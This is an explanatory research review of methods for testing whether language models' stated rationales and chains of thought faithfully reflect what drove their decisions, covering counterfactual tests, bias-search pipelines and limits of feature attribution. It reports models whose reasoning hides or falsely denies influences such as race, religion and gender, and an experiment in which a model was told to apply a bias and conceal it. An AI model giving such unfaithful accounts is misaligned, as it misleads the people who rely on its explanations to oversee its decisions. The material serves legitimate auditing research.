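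Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger difference on reading-comprehension questions. Llama-3-8B's chain of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about its own answers by 24.0 points, and about other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Chains of thought helped far more than explanations written after the answer, which added 3 to 4 points. One likely reason they helped so much is that a chain of thought about a passage often lists what the passage does and doesn't contain, which helps with any other question about it. Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for the Qwen 3 models, whose final explanations were more useful than their much longer chains of thought.

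### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened for about 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the judge. The figure probably overstates the harm, because it includes pairs that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

One example is a version of the trolley problem. A car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the two male doctors, male executive and other man inside. Or it can swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the genders. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to keep the car on course again, but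 it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and reversed its choice in the same way. In both versions, both models chose the option that killed the men. Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be chance, though it would be quite a coincidence if both were.

The researchers also measured how strongly each feature was associated with misleading explanations, by dividing the rate of such explanations when the feature differed between the two cases by the rate when it didn't. For income predictions, the ratio was 1.60 for education and 1.29 for occupation (1.4 and 1.25 in the paper's main text), but about 1.0 for race, sex and age. For breast cancer, it was 1.83 for radiation therapy and close to 1 for the degree of malignancy, even though malignancy influenced the answers most. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe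 how they use features relevant to the task, and aren't mainly hiding social bias. A feature's influence was a poor guide to how well models explained it, so a team can't assume that a rationale is most reliable about the factors that most influenced the decision.

A ratio of 1.0 doesn't rule out individual failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000 and gave her job as the main reason. When the researchers changed her race to Black and her marital status to divorced, the model predicted that she earned less. Its explanation had mentioned neither feature. Because both changed, this pair can't show which of them mattered.

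### Why the test cases should change several considerations

For aggregate judgments, changing several considerations at once is worth that loss of detail. Suppose a tester takes the choice between A and B and turns one of A's advantages into an equal advantage for B. Even if that advantage is importance, the largest, the sum falls only from +1.1 to +0.1, and the model still recommends A more often than not. A predictor that always answered "A" would match the model's usual recommendation every time without reading the rationale, so the rationale could not improve its predictions, and NSG would be zero divided by zero. Reversing two advantages is much more informative because it switches the recommendation to B for 12 of the 15 possible pairs.

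Changing a single factor can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method from *Walk the Talk?* to the cancer data, it created a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

Now suppose the team asks the model about two more directions, C and D, which differ in only three ways.

| Consideration | Contribution towards C | Named in the rationale for A? |
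|---|---|---|
| Fit with the team's skills | +0.3 | No |
| Resemblance to past successful papers | +0.3 | No |
| Novelty | −0.4 | Yes |
| **Sum of all three** | **+0.2** | |
| **Sum of those named** | **−0.4** | |

The full sum favours C, so the model usually picks C. Novelty is the only consideration in the rationale for A on which C and D differ, so a reader who relies on that rationale predicts D. The prediction is wrong even though everything in the rationale is true and the reader applied it correctly.

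This pair reveals the omission, but the choice is close. A sum of +0.2 gives C a 55% chance, so the model would pick D, as the reader predicted, in 45% of runs. The tester would need about 800 runs to establish that C is the usual choice. If the tester instead gives C a lead of two units on both fit and resemblance, the sum rises to +0.8 and the chance of C rises to 69%. About 50 runs would then be enough, and a reader of the rationale would still predict D.

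Inconsistent answers limit the score of even a perfect explanation. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit using a hypothetical predictor that always gives the judge's most common answer, which would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 36% and 35%, so inconsistency accounts for a minority of the errors in their data. Inconsistency would matter far more in a test made up of close choices like C and D.

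### Choosing the cases

A case that differs too much from the original one tests something other than the explanation. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. When Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of differing features from one to three and then five, Qwen3-32B's NSG fell each time.

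For such cases, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* lets the observer answer that the explanation doesn't settle the matter. A cautious reader might say this about C and D, because the rationale for A doesn't mention fit or resemblance. Allowing that answer helps a tester distinguish a rationale that covers few cases from one that leads readers to the wrong prediction.

The results also depend on how the tester writes the new cases. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to new yes/no questions, which were written using seven methods, such as replacing a key term or adding background facts. The effect of explanations on accuracy ranged from −2 to +6 points, depending on the method. With explanations, overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of only 0.05 that may well be chance, but people's average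 confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A team may therefore find a rationale enlightening and still have learned very little about what the model will recommend next.

There is no neutral way to make these choices. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) covers tests for explanations that score or select parts of the input. The researchers proved that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They traced such conflicts to the tester's choices about what the explanation claims, which comparisons count and how to combine the results, and they argue that the tester has to justify each choice from the explanation's purpose. For a team worried about imitation of past papers, an average over ordinary cases could hide repeated failures on the few pairs where resemblance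 decides the outcome.

### Choosing the predictor

Normalizing the gain doesn't make scores from different predictors comparable. In Mayne and colleagues' data, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 0.34, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 0.23. The explanations score lower with Gemini, although its final accuracy is higher. Scores can also fall as newer predictors replace older ones. If a newer predictor starts at 75% instead of 70% and still finishes at 79%, NSG drops from 0.30 to 0.16 even though the explanations haven't changed. A tester should therefore publish the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations, and compare rationales only with the same predictors.

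A predictor may also be so good at the task that it barely uses the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that infers people's professions from their biographies. The classifiers were wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Predictors that had seen only the task description and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they reproduced many of the classifiers' mistakes without seeing any explanations. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

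The researchers also hid the class names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". But a sham explanation that only linked Class_0 to the word "surgeon" then beat every genuine method in the comparison. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a sham as a control, using several predictors, and testing more cases in which the classifier is wrong.

Research directions have no agreed right answers, so a tester can't identify the judge's errors. The tester can instead look for pairs on which the predictor would choose differently from the judge. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, similarly kept questions on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer.

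Hase and Potts used the test to train models, rewarding chains of thought that helped a predictor. The training improved detection of a planted cue's influence by 35 points when the related cases differed by that cue, but it improved accuracy by only 2 points when they were more general variations on a question. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had more success with rules about refusing requests, where training raised another model's accuracy in predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. These studies used different measures, but their results suggest that it is easier to teach a model to report a single cue or an explicit rule than to explain its judgments in general.

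### What a good score leaves open

A rationale can omit half of the considerations and still score well. Suppose the test cases vary all eight considerations independently, each favouring one option or the other by a single unit. A reader who knew only the exact weights of the four considerations in the rationale for A would predict the model's usual choice 83% of the time. If this reader would have to guess at random without the rationale, NSG would be 0.66, well above any model's overall score in Mayne and colleagues' study.

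Omitting a single consideration reduces accuracy even less. A reader who knew every weight except the one on resemblance to past successes would be right 89% of the time. If the two options in every test pair, including C and D, resembled past successes equally, the omission would not reduce accuracy.

An explanation can also predict a model's decisions well while citing the wrong reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the model's predictions fairly accurately, even though the model never uses race.

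The error can also hide a factor that the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still mislead people about which features the model uses. They built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, and an explanation that replaced these with acceptable features such as previous time in jail. Legal and criminal justice experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's actual rules.

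Realistic test cases make this problem harder to detect. Cases taken from real data, like those Mayne and colleagues use, preserve correlations such as the likely one between tractability and resemblance. A rationale that cites tractability could therefore predict decisions well even if the judge responds only to resemblance. Such cases are fine for estimating how useful a rationale will be on ordinary proposals. To find out which consideration the judge uses, the tester also needs pairs like C and D, which differ in resemblance but not in tractability.

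Researchers disagree about whether tests of this kind measure faithfulness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that a test which looks only at outputs can show that a model's explanations are consistent, but not that they describe its inner workings. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the output, the model's reasoning depends on that input. The reply is convincing for a team that wants to know whether resemblance affects recommendations, since the team doesn't need to know how the network computes them. But it justifies testing with changed inputs more than it justifies relying on the predictor's score, because a predictor can be right by using a correlated feature.

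A bad score is ambiguous too. In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the outcomes were equivalent. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine whether this explanation was faithful, because their test scores a single answer as right or wrong. They suggest sampling the judge and the predictor repeatedly and comparing how often each picks each option. If the judge's choices were split almost evenly, a rationale for C that called the choice nearly even would then score better than one that presented C as the clear winner.

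## Searching for influences the rationale leaves out

The tests so far work best for considerations that someone has thought to list. To find an influence that nobody has listed, an experimenter needs a way to generate candidate influences and to check many of them.

### Cues chosen by hand

Researchers usually choose which influences to test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés and changed details such as the name, so that the applicant seemed Black or white, male or female. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, the models treated the versions almost alike. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage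 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. A gap also appeared when the résumés were anonymous but listed an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one.

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never acknowledged either. Karvonen and Marks found this omission because race and gender are obvious things to test. If the models had also favoured applicants who wrote formally, the experiment would have missed it.

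### Letting a model propose the factors

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that automates the choice of what to test. They presented it in *Biases in the Blind Spot* at the machine learning conference ICML.

1. A language model reads 30 varied cases and proposes factors that might sway a decision. It doesn't see any of the decisions.
2. A second model writes two versions of every case, one with more of the factor and one with less. A third model checks samples of these edits, and the pipeline drops the factor if too many of them change something else as well.
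3. The pipeline also drops any factor that the model under test cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
4. The model under test reasons about each version and decides, once per version.
5. McNemar's test compares how often the decision flips in each direction. The threshold for significance gets stricter as the number of factors rises.
6. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision flipped. The factor counts as unmentioned if the reasoning gives it as a justification in at most 30% of these pairs.

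The researchers applied this to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student, with 766 to 2,500 cases per factor. The pipeline started with a small batch of cases and abandoned unpromising factors early, which saved about a third of the cost. The study cost about $5,000 in model fees.

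The pipeline produced 52 findings, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, averaging 3.4. In hiring, most were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than the gaps Karvonen and Marks had found, possibly because reasoning before deciding tends to shrink them. The findings cover far fewer than 52 influences because the pipeline often tested the same one in several ways, such as testing gender in hiring by swapping pronouns, changing first names and adding words such as "male" to a job title. Besides effects of gender, race and religion, it found that some models favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require Spanish, and loan applicants who wrote formally or in flawless English.

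### What the flipped decisions show

The finding about English shows how the test works. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, judged 2,191 loan applications, each in a flawless version and a version full of grammatical errors. It approved the flawless version 3.5 points more often. Working back from the published effect and p-value, the two decisions must have differed for about 220 applications. In roughly 148 of these, the model approved only the flawless version (*b*), and in roughly 72, only the one with errors (*c*). McNemar's test ignores the applications on which the decisions agreed and computes

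χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 76² / 220 ≈ 26

If the errors made no difference, the flips would split about evenly, and a value this large would occur less than once in a million tries. The threshold has to be strict because 77 factors reached this stage for Gemma, and at the usual 5% level about four would pass by chance even if none had any influence. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided 5% by the number of factors, which gives 0.065% here.

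The test took about 4,400 responses, compared with about 1,740 to detect resemblance by rerunning one case. But it covers many cases, and a large set will include close ones, whereas someone who tests a single case may pick a clear-cut one that the factor can hardly change. Pairing also removes the differences between applicants, which reduces the margin of error on Gemma's 3.5 points to about ±1.3. The paper's own interval, 1.1 to 6.0 points, is wider because it comes from a formula for two unrelated groups. That probably explains why a third of the published intervals include zero even though every finding passed the stricter paired test.

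But the average doesn't show what influenced any particular decision. Gemma rejected 72 applications in flawless English while approving the same applications with errors, presumably by chance. Chance should produce about as many flips in the other direction, so it could account for roughly half of the 148 that look like a penalty for bad grammar. One response per version isn't enough to tell which ones. An applicant who wants to know whether grammar led to their rejection would need many runs of both versions of their application.

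The same caution applies to the paper's most striking examples. In one, changing a single sentence about a loan applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but its reasoning never cited religion. When it rejected the applicant, it treated his debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, and when it approved him, it decided that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across the dataset, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude called this "exceptionally high for a janitor", suspected fraud and rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when it described him as African American.

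A model might produce the same contrast from two runs on an identical application, if it happened to reject it in one run and approve it in the other and then argued for each decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar when models decided whether to use a software tool. The researchers could often read the decision from a model's internal activity before it began to reason. When they altered that activity to change the decision, the written reasoning often justified the new one. The loan examples therefore show how readily a model can argue either side from the same facts, but a single pair can't show that religion or race changed the decision.

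### Where the search fails

The pipeline can't find a factor that nobody proposes. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan search on Gemma five times, it found a gender effect every time, an effect of English proficiency four times and an effect of ethnicity only twice, so one run is not enough. Some influences also aren't in the cases themselves. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked models to rank four applicants and found that the first one listed gained about a tenth of a place. A model that proposes factors by reading applications one at a time is unlikely to think of their order.

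*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes another search method, which starts with known biases of AI judges, such as a preference for longer answers. A second model writes answers that exploit these biases, and the judge's mistakes suggest related biases to try next. This method needs a starting list, but it uses the judge's decisions, which the other pipeline's proposer never receives. Experts can also suggest influences. For research proposals, someone who knows the field would be more likely than a model that has read 30 proposals to suggest resemblance to past papers.

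Even if someone proposes resemblance, it may be impossible to test. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed factors, and 65% of those for hiring, because the edits changed too much. Longer résumés also contained more achievements, and the edit for school prestige replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. The method works best for factors that a few words can change, such as a name, and worst for those that are hard to separate from an applicant's merits. Resemblance is hard to change without changing anything else, so the pipeline might well discard the factor that the team most wants to know about.

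The 30% threshold is also a choice. The researchers report that moving it to 20% or 40% would reclassify few factors, because most mention rates are either very low or very high. But any fixed threshold is awkward, because some decisions flip by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted students 4.3 points more often when the application described a woman, and the published figures imply that gender caused only about 27% of the flips. If the model's reasoning had cited gender in exactly those flips, the pipeline would still have classified gender as unmentioned. The actual mention rate was 10.9%, which is still well below 27%, but 27% is a fairer benchmark than 30%. The benchmark will differ for each factor.

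Another problem is that the pipeline counts dismissing a factor as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, sometimes noted a loan applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background affected the decision anyway, the reasoning contains a false denial, which is worse than an omission, but the pipeline would leave the case out of its results.

The test can also miss individual small effects. With 1,600 pairs and a typical correction, it reliably detects only effects of at least about 4.6 points if a fifth of decisions flip. In a follow-up, the researchers tested nine factors on Gemma 3 12B, using three fresh sets of edits to the résumés. Four factors that the pipeline had flagged in earlier runs raised acceptance by 1.6 points on average, and five that it hadn't flagged raised it by 2.0. One of those five, willingness to relocate, had an effect of 2.2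 to 3.1 points every time. The follow-up didn't check whether Gemma cited these factors openly, so it may have cited some of them, but the results show that a factor can influence decisions even when the test finds no significant effect.

Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because strict thresholds exclude borderline findings. Strict thresholds do make the list of detected influences incomplete, but they tend to exaggerate the sizes of the effects on it. When a true effect lies near the threshold, the estimates that pass are mostly those that chance has made too large.

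A tester who suspects several weak influences can change them together. For the choice between A and B, the tester could rewrite the proposals so that they match on team fit, resemblance and crowding. The sum would fall from +1.1 to +0.3 and the chance of A from 75% to 57%, a much larger change than removing any one of the three would produce. The result would show that the rationale had left out something substantial, though not how much each factor contributed.

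When a search finds no hidden influence, researchers need to check whether it could have detected one. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias and hide it, in 40 different ways, and the pipeline caught 34. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 comparisons of demographic groups in hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction. To find out what they might have missed, they planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They recovered one of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They also used minimal prompts, mostly with reasoning switched off. Karvonen and Marks had found almost no bias in older models with simple prompts either, so the newer models might still show bias when the prompt includes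 a company's details.

### Which omissions matter

A long enough search will turn up many small influences, and few readers would want a rationale that lists them all. One way to choose which to include is by average effect, but the average mixes close decisions with clear ones, so it can understate how much a factor affects the close ones. If only a fifth of applications are close enough for a factor to sway, an average effect of 3.4 points means an effect of 17 points among those.

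By this measure, the largest influences did appear in the models' reasoning. In one hiring test, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location every time the decision flipped. The same factor can be cited in one setting and mostly left out in another. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points when a model screened résumés, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. In Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, good English raised acceptance by only 3.5 points and was cited in 1% of responses.

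Size can't be the only criterion, because the decision-maker may have no right to use even a small influence. Arcuschin and colleagues leave the user to judge which influences are legitimate, which can be difficult. Favouring Spanish speakers, for example, could reflect a reasonable preference for language skills or a response to apparent ethnicity. When the researchers tried other languages on four models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and +2. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. The samples were small and none of the effects remained significant after correction, but the pattern suggests that the models were responding partly to apparent ethnicity. Resemblance to past papers is similarly ambiguous, since it may be a sign that a method works, but favouring it may only reward imitation.

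The third criterion is whether the reader would have acted differently. If the team gives no credit for resemblance, A is still a better choice than B, so leaving resemblance out of that rationale is harmless. In the choice between C and D, the same correction turns +0.2 into −0.1, so the team should pick D and the omission is misleading. Before reading any recommendations, a team can decide which factors it would want to discount. For an auditor in a country where lenders are not allowed to consider religion, any reliable effect of religion would be a reason to act.

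One argument for treating a small hidden bias as serious is that its effects add up. A shift of 3.4 percentage points changes about 34 decisions in every thousand, and the changes don't cancel out. In six of the seven models, all 43 findings about gender and race favoured women or minorities. Someone reading a single explanation can't correct for the bias, because each explanation looks reasonable by itself. A reader who saw only the janitor's rejection would probably agree that his income looked odd. Karvonen and Marks add that developers have made race and gender a priority, so if these biases survive, others that get less attention probably do too.

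Such omissions can also reasonably be called ordinary selectivity. A rationale explains one decision, and a factor with a small average effect seldom decides the outcome. If Gemma cited grammar in every rejection, it would usually give the applicant a poor explanation of what went wrong. People also leave slight influences out of their reasons, and both people and models may be unaware of them.

This defence works when a rationale for one loan omits a slight preference for formal writing. It is much weaker for religion or race, because readers would object to an effect of any size. It also fails if the factor changes how the model describes everything else, for example if the model calls the same debt ratio insurmountable for one applicant and manageable for another. To find out whether the factor is responsible, a tester could run both versions of the application many times and have a judge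 who can't see the factor rate how harshly the reasoning describes the unchanged facts. If the ratings differ, the stated reasons are slanted, and mentioning the missing factor wouldn't make them reliable.

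## Deciding whether a rationale is complete

A team that has searched for missing influences also needs a way to decide when a rationale includes enough of them. Someone who calls a rationale complete could mean any of these things:

- It lists every influence on the judgment.
- The contributions it states add up to the whole judgment.
- It answers the reader's question to a stated tolerance, so that whatever it leaves out is too small to matter for that question.

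The rationale for A names only four of the eight considerations, so it doesn't list every influence. Those four contribute +0.6 and all eight sum to +1.1, so the rationale doesn't add up to the judgment either. Whether it answers the reader's question depends on what the reader asked.

### Why nobody can list every influence

The blogger Nostalgebraist puts the case against full lists simply in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. A difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors. People don't have conscious access to all of them, and writing down even the ones they know about could take an enormous number of words. Nobody expects this of a person who explains a decision, so Nostalgebraist asks why we should expect it of a language model. (Nostalgebraist has since withdrawn the post's account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment, but this argument doesn't depend on it.)

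The length of a rationale is a separate problem from the judge's access to what influenced the judgment. A judge who knows all the influences can shorten the rationale by leaving out the smallest, but if the judge doesn't know some of them, the rationale might leave out a large one.

Philosophers of science addressed the length problem decades ago. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. Each has its own causes, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless, and those have causes too. Lewis calls the whole truth about this history the whole explanation, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could know or convey it.

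He adds that there is no single right way to divide a history into causes. The tyre's baldness, for example, can be divided into the baldness of its inner half and that of its outer half. Similarly, the table for A and B treats tractability as one consideration, but someone else might split it into whether the data exist, whether the method works and whether the team can finish within a year. The number of influences depends on who draws up the list, so "four out of eight" means little unless the tester and the reader agree on the list.

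Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagines an ideal text that would explain an event in full, including the relevant laws, their derivation from theory and the mechanism at work. Everyday explanations convey parts of this text. If someone says that a Geiger counter is clicking because a nearby rock contains uranium, they convey part of it even though they leave out radioactive decay and how the counter works. Railton therefore places statements on a continuum instead of dividing them into explanations and non-explanations. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of how much information a statement conveys, so a tester could not use his continuum to measure how complete a rationale is.

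Railton gives the example of a healthy milkweed plant with a 0.9999 chance of surviving the next 24 hours. Spraying it with a herbicide cuts this to 0.05. If the plant survives anyway, he argues, the spraying belongs in the explanation even though it made survival less likely. Likewise, the compute cost belongs in a full explanation of why the model chose A, although it counted against A.

Railton also thinks that the explanation of a chance event should end with its probability, because if there were a reason why it happened this time, it wouldn't be a matter of chance. If the variation between the model's runs is random, a full account of the judgment would end with the 75% chance of choosing A, without explaining why this run produced A. A rationale that presents A as the only reasonable choice therefore goes further than a full account could.

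*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, gives a reason specific to these models. They often process the same information along several pathways at once, combining memorized facts, rules of thumb and exact procedures, but written reasoning goes one step at a time. The survey concludes that a single rationale can capture at most one pathway. That seems too strong, because a writer can describe simultaneous influences one after another, as the table for A and B does. Barez and colleagues ask for something more achievable, a simplified causal model that identifies the important causes and correctly describes how they relate.

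### What a judge knows but can't tell

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) discusses the access problem, starting with skills such as cycling. Someone can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, or while believing a wrong account of it. Recognizing a face is similar. British police at the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and even then the picture was only one clue among others. Polanyi thinks doctors rely on the same kind of knowledge to diagnose disease, which is why students have to practise at the bedside under a teacher. Research taste seems similar, since students mostly learn it by working with someone who has it.

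He cites an experiment in which two psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. People began to anticipate the shocks correctly, but when asked which syllables came before a shock, they named the wrong ones. A skilled judge can therefore give a wrong list of influences.

But the psychologists knew which syllables preceded the shocks, and Polanyi accepts that outside observers can identify some of the movements that make up a skill. A tester may therefore be able to measure factors that a judge can't report. Measurement is the only option for a model that developers have trained to pick the better research idea without writing reasons.

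Polanyi also sees a limit to this kind of analysis, because a clue looks different when someone examines it by itself, and a performer who concentrates on the separate parts of a skill performs it worse. If the same is true of judging research, asking a judge to rate eight considerations before choosing could change the choice. A team can check this by collecting some decisions with the ratings and some without. The team doesn't have to settle whether a language model has tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because a shift in the choices would matter either way.

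### Why a list of weights leaves questions open

Even if the model listed all eight considerations with their correct weights, the list wouldn't explain why compute cost has a weight of −0.6. Perhaps the model learned this weight from reviews by researchers with little computing power. We could then ask why its training data contained so many of those reviews, and we could keep asking such questions indefinitely, as we could about the causes of the car crash.

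This regress is usually harmless. The team wants to know how much compute cost counted, and it can disagree with the weight without knowing where the weight came from. Explaining the weight is useful when the explanation would change what the team does. For example, a team with plenty of computing power would probably give the cost less weight if it learned that the original weight came from researchers who had very little.

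A more serious difficulty is that a consideration may have no fixed weight. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that whether something is a reason, and for what, depends on the other features of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's humour can be a reason to make it if the audience will appreciate it, a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre, and no reason if the remark is also offensive. Similarly, novelty might count in favour of a project the team can complete, count for nothing if the project is impossible, and count against it if a student needs a dependable result for a thesis.

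One response is to build the conditions into the reason. Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, illustrates this with promises. My promise to do something is a reason to do it, but perhaps only if the act isn't immoral and nobody forced me to promise. Dancy sees no obvious point where the list of conditions has to end. He also argues that these conditions are enablers, which allow the promise to count as a reason but aren't reasons themselves. A rationale that names novelty but omits the conditions under which novelty counts could therefore be accurate about this choice and still mislead a reader about the next one.

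Dancy's opponents reply that reasons may interact in regular ways that a finite set of rules could describe. The philosopher Selim Berker goes further and argues that if no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it is hard to say what it means for a reason to count in favour of something.

This debate is about what we actually have reason to do, whereas a tester wants to know what influenced a choice. A language model is a finite program, so some finite rule combines its considerations. But that rule may be no shorter than the network's billions of parameters, so a tester still has to find out how much a short table of contributions leaves out.

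### Making the contributions add up

Feature attribution is a family of methods that give each input to a machine-learning model a number for its contribution to the output. In this field, completeness has an exact definition. For a model *f*, a case *x* and a baseline, which is a case or set of cases to compare it with, the contributions φ must satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

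In the invented judgment, *f* is the sum *S*. The natural baseline is a pair of directions that don't differ on anything, for which *S* is 0. The eight contributions add up to +1.1, so the table is complete in this sense.

But contributions can add up to the correct total even if some are missing. Suppose a rationale left out resemblance (+0.3) and time to first result (−0.3) but gave the correct contributions of the other six considerations. Those six would still add up to +1.1 because the two missing contributions cancel out, so the team would see the correct total without learning about resemblance.

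Interactions cause another problem. Suppose novelty adds 0.4 only when the project is tractable, and tractability has no other effect.

| Project | Added to the sum |
|---|---|
| Neither novel nor tractable | 0 |
| Novel but not tractable | 0 |
| Tractable but not novel | 0 |
| Novel and tractable | +0.4 |

A project with both novelty and tractability loses 0.4 if either is removed. These losses total 0.8, but the two considerations together add only 0.4, so the losses can't be treated as additive contributions.

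The Shapley value solves this by adding the considerations one at a time and averaging how much each one contributes over all possible orders. Whichever of novelty and tractability comes first adds nothing, and the other then adds 0.4. Each therefore averages 0.2, which gives the correct total of 0.4. With eight considerations there are 40,320 orders, but the calculation needs the model's output for only 256 combinations.

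The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but 0.2 isn't the effect of any change the team could make. Removing novelty from a tractable project subtracts 0.4, and removing it from an intractable one subtracts nothing. Suppose this interaction is part of the original judgment and the team gives no credit for novelty. If the team subtracts the Shapley value, it gets +0.9 and a 71% chance of A. The correct figures are +0.7 and 67%.

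Dancy makes a related objection to isolating one reason's contribution, which he compares to asking how well a footballer's team would have done with nobody else on the field. The Shapley value includes this case in its average, and when there are only two considerations, the case gets half the weight.

### What an exact total can't tell the reader

Two judges who reason differently can also have the same Shapley values. Suppose one judge always adds 0.2 for novelty and 0.2 for tractability, and another adds 0.4 only when a project has both. For a project that is novel and tractable, each factor has a Shapley value of 0.2 under either judge. If the project stopped being novel, the first judge's score would drop by 0.2 and the second's by 0.4, but a reader with only the Shapley values couldn't tell which drop to expect.

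*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result, which covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if each feature's contribution depends only on that feature when the features don't interact. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP (based on Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

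Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly raising one feature would raise or lower the model's output, and has only the attributions to go on. Let sensitivity be the chance that the user correctly answers "raise", and specificity the chance that the user correctly answers "lower", each for the least favourable model of that kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the attributions and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. No way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better result.

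For example, suppose a model has one feature, a rating *x* that adds *x*² − *x* to a project's score, and the baseline is *x* = 0. At *x* = 1 the rating adds 0, as it does at the baseline, so any complete method must give it a contribution of zero. Yet raising the rating to 2 would add 2 to the score. Completeness ties the contribution only to the difference in score between the case and the baseline, which doesn't determine how the score would respond to other changes in the rating. The proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

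People draw this faulty conclusion in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote clinical trial researchers who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

However, the theorem applies only if the model is flexible enough to behave differently away from the case, as ordinary neural networks are, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user asks about. If the model is a plain weighted sum, most attribution methods describe it correctly, so the eight contributions in the invented table show what would happen if a consideration changed. The theorem also describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better.

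Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. These results show that the problem occurs in ordinary trained models, but they don't show how badly attributions would do on research recommendations, because the networks weren't language models.

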